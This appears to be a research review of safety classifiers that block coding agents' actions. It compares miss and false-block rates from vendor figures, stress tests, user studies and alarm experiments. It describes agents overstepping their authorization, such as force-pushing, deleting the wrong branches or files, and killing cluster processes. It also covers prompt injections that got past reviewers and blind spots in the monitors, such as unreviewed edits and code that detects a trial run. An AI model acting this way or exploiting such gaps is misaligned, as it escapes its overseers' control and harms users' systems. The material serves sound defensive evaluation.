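The share of attacks is unrealistic too, at 81% in that collection and more than 80% in Fokou's test. This distorts any score that combines the miss rate and the false-block rate, and any threshold that a developer picks by maximizing such a score, though it doesn't distort the two rates when they are reported separately. False-block rates measured on real traffic avoid the artificial mix.

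Results also depend heavily on how people phrase their requests. Sequeira and Iqbal built a larger benchmark in which users often state important details themselves, such as the account to pay. In the older benchmarks, a user might say only "read the file and pay the bill", so the account number comes from a file that an attacker could have edited. Sequeira and Iqbal's blocker uses past runs to learn where each argument normally comes from. It allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs on the new benchmark, but only 64.4% on the older ones when applied without retraining.

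Retraining the blocker on the older benchmarks raised the share of legitimate work it allowed to only 69.1%, while Progent, a rival blocker that uses written policies, allowed 93.7%. On the new benchmark, Progent allowed 69.2%, less than the other blocker. A developer's choice of benchmark could therefore determine which blocker appears to preserve more legitimate work.

Another problem is that replaying recorded runs can overstate the loss. Sequeira and Iqbal count a legitimate run as lost if the blocker stops any action in it, because a recording cannot show what the agent would have tried instead. On the ORBIT tasks at a threshold of 0.5, this method would report a 28% loss, while the measured drop in completed work was 3.5 points.

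The most serious weakness is in the labels. Calling a block false requires knowing that the action was legitimate, and benchmark designers know this because they wrote the scenario. Sequeira and Iqbal label a run as legitimate if the agent completed the task and nobody had planted instructions in anything it could read. A real blocker cannot check the second condition. The label could also cover an agent that completed its task by deleting a colleague's job, since no attacker was involved.

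Sankar and colleagues gave their blocker an accurate database and used a separate model to simulate the screen on which customers confirm an action. Many deployed blockers have neither the database nor the screen. Sequeira and Iqbal also exclude ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices, so the false-block rates on their benchmarks leave out the cases in which even a well-informed blocker would have to guess or ask. "Cancel my job" is one such case when the user has two jobs running.

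## Deployment figures from Claude Code and Codex

Benchmark designers decide how many attacks to include, and they write the labels. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex, two blockers that their own engineers use. The legitimate actions come from real sessions, so an artificial mix of attacks and legitimate actions is less of a problem. The harmful actions are still few or synthetic, and each company evaluated its own product.

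Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as an optional preview on a single plan. By November 2026, it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). As a result, many people now work at an operating point they didn't choose.

### What auto mode reviews

Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without review. Edits to files inside the project directory also skip review, because Anthropic expects developers to inspect and undo them through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the machine. Users can exempt narrow commands, such as running the tests, but auto mode suspends any exemption broad enough to let arbitrary code run.

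The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or tool results, either of which could manipulate it. A separate scanner checks tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, the file of project instructions that the agent follows, so a line such as "never force push" applies to both the agent and the classifier.

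This protection against manipulation also hides some of the agent's state from the classifier. In the cancelled job, the classifier is shown that the agent ran a query but not what the query returned. It compensates with strict rules about permission. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not permit a batch deletion. In the current version, described in Anthropic's configuration guide, a user can override most rules by asking for the exact action, but this does not override the built-in rule against sending data outside.

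The strict classifier also blocks legitimate work. By default it treats only the working directory and the current project's repositories as trusted, so it blocks writes to a company's cloud storage until someone lists that storage as trusted. A team that has just installed Claude Code may therefore get more false blocks than one that has described its systems.

### The March 2026 figures

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives an immediate yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same text again and reasons before it answers. Anthropic tested both on three sets of actions:

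| | False blocks: 10,000 real actions | Misses: 52 real overeager actions | Misses: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage sees only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can release actions but cannot block any that the first stage allowed. It released about 95% of the legitimate actions it saw and about 11% of the real harmful ones. Both stages have the same information, so the gain comes from longer reasoning.

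The 17% is the weakest number in the table. It is nine cases out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

The false-block rate is based on far more data, but it depends on the assumption that the 10,000 actions were legitimate. If one in 1,000 was harmful, the sample contained about ten harmful actions, and roughly eight of the 40 blocks were correct.

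In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no version that improved results overall.

### When the strict first stage is worth using alone

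Suppose that one in 1,000 reviewed actions is harmful. Anthropic does not publish a base rate, so this number is an assumption. In a million reviewed actions, the real-case error rates would then give:

| Setting | Missed harms | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No blocker | 1,000 | 0 |
| Full pipeline | 170 | 3,996 |
| First stage alone | 66 | 84,915 |
| Block everything | 0 | 999,000 |

Using the first stage alone prevents 104 more harms than the full pipeline and adds 80,919 false blocks. It is the better choice only if a missed harm is more than about 780 times (80,919 / 104) as bad as a false block. By the same method, the full pipeline is better than no blocker once that ratio passes about 5, and blocking everything is better than the first stage alone only above about 14,000.

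In general, the first stage alone is worth using when

C_M / C_B > ((1 − π) / π) × (0.085 − 0.004) / (0.17 − 0.066),

where π is the base rate. At a base rate of one in 100 the break-even ratio is about 77, and at one in 10,000 it is about 7,800. So an honest range for the base rate matters more than another decimal place in the error rates.

The gap of 10.4 percentage points in the miss rates is also uncertain, because it comes from about five of the 52 cases. It could plausibly be from 4 to 21 points, which would put the break-even between about 400 and 2,000 at the original base rate. For attempts to leak data, the break-even is about 2,100 with the synthetic miss rates and the same base rate. The first stage catches more of these attempts, and the second stage then lets fewer of them through, so dropping the second stage gains less.

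Some actions clearly exceed all of these ratios. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of software containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. If a mistaken block would have caused only one unnecessary retry, blocking was right even on slight suspicion. Most shell commands put far less at risk. Instead of applying one ratio to everything, a developer could use the strict first stage alone for a short list of severe actions and the full pipeline for the rest.

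### How retries lower the cost of a false block

When auto mode blocks an action, the session continues and the agent can try a safer approach. After three denials in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code hands control to the user, or ends the process if it is running without one. Anthropic therefore estimates that a false block usually adds a single retry.

Cheap retries justify a stricter blocker, but how much stricter depends on how often the retry fails. Suppose that a missed harm costs a working day (480 minutes), a retry takes half a minute, and a session that stops for the user loses 30 minutes because the user has gone to do something else:

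| False blocks that end up stopping the session | Average cost of a false block | Missed harm : false block |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30.5 minutes | 16:1 |
| Half | 15.5 minutes | 31:1 |
| One in 20 | 2 minutes | 240:1 |
| None | 0.5 minutes | 960:1 |

Only the last row is above the break-even of 780. With these invented times, the strict first stage would need more than 99% of false blocks to end in a successful retry. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex recovers from more than half of its denials. That is far below 99%, though their figure includes correct denials, which may be harder to recover from because the agent has to change its plan.

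A strict blocker also uses up the permitted retries. In a session with 200 reviewed actions, all legitimate, the full pipeline would make 0.8 false blocks on average, while the first stage alone would make 17, close to the limit of 20. With the first stage alone, the assumption that the only harm from a false block is one retry would fail in many long sessions.

If the agent finds no other route, the user can still step in. In Claude Code, the user can say in the next message that the action was intended and let the agent retry. In Codex, the user can approve one denied action for one retry, which goes back to the reviewer with the approval attached. The reviewer may deny it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

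### Giving the classifier more context

Anthropic changed the classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions and shared the ones the classifier missed. Anthropic mainly gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a repository is public or private and the current state of git. It also added rules about where secrets and confidential material may go.

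These facts help the classifier decide cases that it can't decide from the command alone. Pushing code to a private team repository is routine, but the same push to a public one may leak the code. Resetting a project to its last saved version can destroy a day's work, but only if it has unsaved changes, so the classifier now receives the git status before it evaluates such a command.

Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks makes it unlikely that Anthropic merely patched the examples it had received.

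Anthropic does not report how the rate of false blocks changed. A lower threshold would also have reduced the miss rate, and some of the new rules probably made the classifier stricter, so the fall from 12% to 7% cannot be attributed to better information alone. The 7% should not replace the 17% in the break-even calculation, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, while the 52 earlier cases came from agents trying to help.

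The new context also has gaps. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its host, its name or other information the classifier can read indicates otherwise. If the agent looks up the visibility, the classifier receives the lookup command but not the result. It could therefore treat a public repository with an unremarkable name as private until the user mentions that it is public.

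In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans, partly because it had outperformed 1,053 paid testers in a trial.

### A stress test with 81% misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the spring 2026 version of auto mode on requests much like the cancelled job. They wrote 128 prompts asking an agent to cancel jobs, delete branches, restart services or clear out stored files. Each prompt authorized particular targets, which sat alongside forbidden ones with similar names. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorized the agent to cancel one job but not several others.

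The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| Task | Harmful actions allowed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Clear out stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Delete branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restart services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The two overall rates add up to about 101%, roughly what a blocker would get by stopping a random fifth of all actions. The actual blocker did much better on cancelling jobs, where the rates add up to 64%.

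Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%. One of several reasons for the gap is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode never reviews, and 51 of those edits were harmful. In the test environment, files such as jobs.json stood in for the real systems. When the agent could not find the usual command for cancelling a job, it edited the file. On a real cluster, editing a local list of jobs would not cancel anything, so the test probably overstates this problem for most users. However, unreviewed edits are a serious problem for teams that keep live configuration in their project files.

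But skipped edits explain only part of the difference. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

The larger reason is probably that the test depends on information the classifier does not receive. Whether a job or a branch is the right one depends on a list that the agent has read but the classifier has not. Ji and colleagues found that the classifier seldom flagged the deletion of one wrong branch by its exact name but often flagged the deletion of several at once. It seems to have responded to how much a command would affect, not to whether the user had authorized that target. Anthropic's 52 cases were easier in this respect because an employee or a later review had already recognized each of them as overstepping.

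The classifier was stricter with high-impact targets but no more accurate. In low-impact environments, it missed 88.1% of harmful actions and blocked 9.2% of legitimate ones. For production systems and other high-impact targets, it missed 74.7% of harmful actions and blocked 34.8% of legitimate ones. Applying a lower threshold to the same weak evidence is likely to produce this pattern.

Labeling errors are unlikely to explain the result. A language model judged each action against a fixed list of permitted targets, and a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases. Reversing the six disputed labels changes the miss rate only to 79.6%. The false-block rate may be somewhat inflated, because the agent retried blocked restarts one service at a time and each new block counted separately.

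The blocker made little difference to how many whole tasks the agent finished safely, which rose from 38 of 128 without it to 42 with it. Each task ran only once per condition, so the improvement could be chance. Anthropic's figures are the better guide for a team whose agents mostly write code, but a team that asks agents to tidy up shared clusters should expect error rates closer to those in the stress test.

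### When the harm is inside a script

A blocker also can't always determine a shell command's effects from its text. For example, "make clean" runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile defines for it, which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a requested command also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each has a safe twin with the same request and the same command, but with harmless code behind it. They ran auto mode in Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the result tests Anthropic's design and rules more than its model. They also gave GPT-5.6 Luna different kinds of evidence in a separate set-up:

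| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Model that reads the full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode let most of the harm through. A more suspicious approver prevented most of the harm but blocked three in five harmless commands. Both errors fell only when the approver could see a command's effects. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command in isolation, and gives the approver a short report of what changed. If the approver rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

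Caper also replaced the built-in classifier inside Claude Code, with the same agent and the same approver model. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% of the dangerous tasks, and false blocks on their harmless twins fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. The predictions in the fourth row helped the model avoid harm but left it too uncertain to approve the harmless versions, which shows why running the command matters.

The method works only for effects that software can contain and undo. Caper cuts off the network because nobody can take back an email or a leaked password. Cancelling a job on a shared cluster raises the same problem. Malicious code could also detect the trial run and wait until later to act, and neither benchmark in the study included an attacker who tried this.

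### What Codex sends to its reviewer

In its standard mode, OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can read files, edit a chosen directory and run local commands without network access. Auto-review judges only actions that need to leave the sandbox. It used GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort when Trębacz and colleagues published their figures in April 2026.

This reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI, it typically gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the proposed action. In the cancelled job, this information could show that the identifier came from a real query and, if the query had listed owners, whose job it was. But the reviewer's input can also include an attacker's text and the agent's own arguments. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers, who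 attack a system to test it, misled the reviewer into allowing commands the user had not approved.

In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from the internal use of Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the reviewer, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. The proportions depend heavily on how a team sets up its sandbox.

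OpenAI estimated misses using synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, a miss rate of 9.7%. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the attacks also included destructive deletions and tampering, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the actions it let through were not serious.

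The 9.7% miss rate was measured on synthetic cases and Anthropic's 17% on real ones. Anthropic's pipeline missed only 5.7% of synthetic leaks, so the kind of test may account for the whole difference between the two rates.

The 9.7% also leaves out everything inside the sandbox. If the agent destroys unsaved work in a directory it may edit, no reviewer sees the command. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their benchmarks would never have reached Auto-review. The figure doesn't cover sessions in which the user has turned these protections off either. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Sottiaux said the model had tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary one and then deleted the real one by mistake, most often in sessions with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review.

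One evaluation did run both products on the same attacks. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each:

| Agent | Attacks succeeded without the blocker | Attacks succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Code did better in the test, but auto mode contributed almost nothing to that result because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without a blocker. Many more attacks would have succeeded against Codex without OpenAI's protections, which stopped about two-thirds of them. The test therefore doesn't show which blocker is better. It also used a version of Auto-review that OpenAI had replaced by the time Anthropic published the results.

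### Why an approval rate is not a false-block rate

OpenAI measures usability by the approval rate, which was 99.1% for requests to leave the sandbox. The 0.9% that were denied include both correct denials and false blocks.

Take 10,000 requests, of which the reviewer denies 90, and suppose that the synthetic miss rate of 9.7% also holds for real ones. The same approval rate then fits very different situations:

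| Harmful requests | Correct denials | Harmful requests approved | False blocks | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0.90% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 81 | 0.81% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 0.45% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The approval rate puts a ceiling of about 0.9% on false blocks. But it doesn't show that a reviewer is good, since one that approved everything would have a 100% approval rate.

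Trębacz and colleagues sampled requests that users had already approved. If those users never approved anything harmful, every denial was a false block and the first row applies. But people approve nearly all the prompts they see, so their approval is weak evidence that a request was safe.

OpenAI also gives an approval rate of 99.93% for all actions. This includes actions that ran inside the sandbox without review, so a team could raise the rate by enlarging the sandbox, even if the reviewer's judgement stayed the same. OpenAI's 0.9% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4% because it covers only requests to cross a boundary, which are likely to look riskier than ordinary tool calls.

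### The July 2026 rollback

OpenAI changed its reviewer's instructions in Codex version 0.144.0, released on 9 July 2026, and reversed the change in version 0.144.2, released on 13 July, according to Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*. Vaughan quotes the release note for the later version, in which OpenAI said it had restored the previous policy "after rolling back a prompting regression".

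The quoted note confirms the rollback, but Vaughan's account is the only source for what the new prompt blocked. He reports that it treated ordinary pushes to private repositories as data theft and also stopped routine package publishing and scripts that replace old passwords. He does not say how many actions it blocked. Most of the user complaints he collects are about a different OpenAI classifier, which screens for hacking-related requests, so they are not evidence about Auto-review.

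His account is plausible, because a legitimate push and a leak can be the same command. A prompt that emphasizes data theft more without identifying the private repositories will tend to make the reviewer more suspicious of both. Kudum and colleagues' code reviewers also changed their risk estimates when only the stated penalties changed, so a developer cannot predict the effect of new wording by reading it.

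A team can use the approval rate to catch this kind of mistake before release by running last month's requests through both the old and new prompts and comparing the results. With 720 requests, a rise in the denial rate from 1% to 5% would mean about 36 denials instead of seven. Nearly all the extra denials would be false blocks, unless 4% of last month's requests caused harm that nobody noticed.

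## Studies of human approvers and of users who turn blocking off

Whether a blocker's error rates are acceptable depends on what would check the agent's actions without it. Anthropic's own classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions. Anthropic says the classifier is still a large improvement for someone who runs the agent with every check bypassed, but concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each request carefully. It therefore matters how many users read carefully, and how many have stopped reading or switched the checks off.

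### A trial with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with a coding agent in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way. The classifier in auto mode judged the same commands:

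| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest.

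The testers also had no stake in the code, while a developer with a real production database has more reason to read before approving. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic, which makes the product, gives no false-block rate for the ordinary prompts in the trial.

The trial's main limit for studying hidden state is that the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so it mostly measured whether people were paying attention. In the cancelled-job case, the command looks ordinary, though the user may recognize at once that the job isn't theirs. The classifier did badly on requests like this in Ji and colleagues' stress test, but the trial does not show how people would do on them.

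### Approvers who see more harmful requests

People stopped far more in studies where harmful requests were common. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' test of approval screens were unsafe, and volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe ones even with the least informative screen.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group had to decide on every action and stopped 59.6% of the overreaching ones. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight of the legitimate actions and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the person. This group stopped 53.9% of the overreaching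 actions.

If extra prompts made people careless, the second group should have done better. But participants took only about 11 minutes in total, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Some of the overreach was also mild. For example, most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight.

A third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. They stopped only about 40% of the overreach. Letting users choose how strict a blocker is may therefore leave them making most decisions when prompted.

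Experience does not seem to make people stricter either. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have grown careless with agents, but better code from the agents could also explain the results. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so they could not separate these explanations.

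Knowing about the risks does not reliably make people review actions more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among the rest. Most of that gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports, and developers who know about incidents may be more willing to admit to careless approvals.

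### Rules and modes that skip the prompts

Usage records show what people do with their own projects, but not why. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. It takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through reflexively. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Plans also give people more to disagree with, but the contrast shows that users do object to some kinds of request.

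Users' settings are better evidence, because a user who has exempted a command no longer reviews it. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. Together, these two groups let the agent run almost any command without a prompt in manual mode. They make up about 48% of all active command-line users, or about 24% if Anthropic's percentages cover only users with a rule.

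At some point, 62% of users had bypassed all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed. Some of these sessions may have run in isolated containers, where bypassing checks is reasonable.

Trębacz and colleagues describe similar habits among Codex users, without giving percentages. Some switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox and the approvals. Others approve commands they don't understand. At OpenAI, a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, and one settings file always allowed a command that launches a second Codex agent with its protections off.

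The reasons people give are consistent with fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of them (28%), the user had set the agent to run without approval, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts a session can otherwise produce. That share is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with checks bypassed, so the count alone can't show that bypassing makes harm more likely, though the two percentages cover different groups of users.

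### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A language model rated the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Under manual approval, 6.3% of flagged sessions contained serious harm, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

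Part of this gap may come from how the pipeline selected sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions in total, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. The pipeline might flag more auto-mode sessions if blocked attempts make harmless sessions look suspicious. It might also flag fewer, and then the real gap would be larger than it looks. Anthropic's article does not give the counts needed to tell.

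Users also chose their own mode, and those who turned on auto mode may have been doing different work. Some of the harm under manual approval may have come from commands that users had exempted from prompts, rather than from prompts they approved carelessly. The comparison also does not cover sessions with checks bypassed, which matter most for judging how dangerous it is to turn a blocker off.

### Alarm experiments

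Psychologists who studied unreliable alarms in aviation distinguish *compliance*, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which means trusting that all is well while it is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, and misses reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while also watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was hard to read, and three of the four groups had an alarm to help them. Failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials:

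| Alarm | Failures announced | False alarms | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.88 s |

Students whose alarm missed four failures in five responded about as fast as those with no alarm. Students with frequent false alarms took more than twice as long, apparently because they checked the gauge before believing the alarm. They also tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent, even though their alarm never missed a failure. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) and reliance (trusting its silence).

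Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found the same asymmetry among 60 students using a warning system that made both kinds of error. When a quarter of the warnings were false, the students ignored the all-clear signals, although 90% of those were correct. In every condition, the students would have been more accurate if they had followed the system, which is discouraging for escalating decisions to a person.

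Other studies have found less harm from false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a collision alert that made 20 errors per 80 aircraft, either ten false alarms and ten misses or, with a lower threshold, 16 false alarms and four misses. With the lower threshold, the pilots complied less but judged conflicts more accurately and did better on a simultaneous steering task. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 real alerts at five control centres. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late.

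The controllers could follow the traffic themselves and often acted before the alert. Someone approving a shell command may have much less information. In 31 of the 290 file-harm reports, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. False alarms probably do more damage when people can't easily check them.

These experiments apply most directly to escalation, where a person has to respond, because a block takes effect whether or not the user believes it. The experiments also measured how people responded to an alarm, not whether they would switch it off.

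### Can a stricter blocker let more harm through?

Over-blocking could increase total harm if it drives users to turn the blocker off. Let m be the blocker's miss rate and u the share of harmful proposals that arise while the blocker is off. The share of harmful actions that run is then

u + (1 − u) × m.

The next table applies this to Anthropic's March 2026 miss rates for real overeager actions, 17% for the full pipeline and 6.6% for the stricter first stage alone:

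| Harmful proposals made with the blocker off | Full pipeline | First stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 7% |
| 10% | 25% | 16% |
| 25% | 38% | 30% |

At any given u, the share of harmful proposals that go unchecked because users turned blocking off, the first stage alone lets less harm through than the full pipeline. But if u is 10% with the full pipeline and 25% with the first stage alone, the first stage lets through more, 30% of harmful proposals against 25%. If nobody turns off the full pipeline, the first stage alone does worse once its u exceeds (0.17 − 0.066) / (1 − 0.066), or about 11%. The users who turn it off could account for much less than 11% of the work, because people whose agents do risky things probably get blocked most often. If their agents propose harmful actions at twice the average rate, 5.6% of the work is enough.

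There is good evidence that people remove protection when it interrupts them. Besides the usage data, Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks altogether.

The evidence that a stricter automatic blocker has the same effect is much weaker, because nearly all of these data concern prompts that make a person stop and answer. When auto mode blocks something, the agent usually tries another route, and the user may not notice. Gusto runs auto mode by default, even though about 10% of its sessions include a denial. Using the first stage alone would interrupt people more, because its false blocks would bring many long sessions close to the limit on denials. But the argument depends on how u changes with the false-block rate, which none of these sources measures. A company could measure this by randomly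 assigning users to different thresholds and recording how many turn the blocker off.

Users lose much more protection by turning off an accurate blocker than an inaccurate one. If manual review stops 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in the trial, a user who bypasses it raises the share that run from 86.4% to 100%. Turning off the full pipeline raises the share from 17% to 100%. Auto-review interrupts people about 200 times less often than manual approval, and Trębacz and colleagues report that it handles most Codex desktop usage inside OpenAI, measured in tokens. Moving users to auto-review improves safety if they came from Full Access, but could reduce it if they had been reading each request carefully.

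Even if strictness does drive users away, the developer can reduce interruptions without raising the blocking threshold. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that letting actions run automatically inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. This approach keeps the checks on actions that leave the sandbox, provided that someone has set its boundaries correctly.
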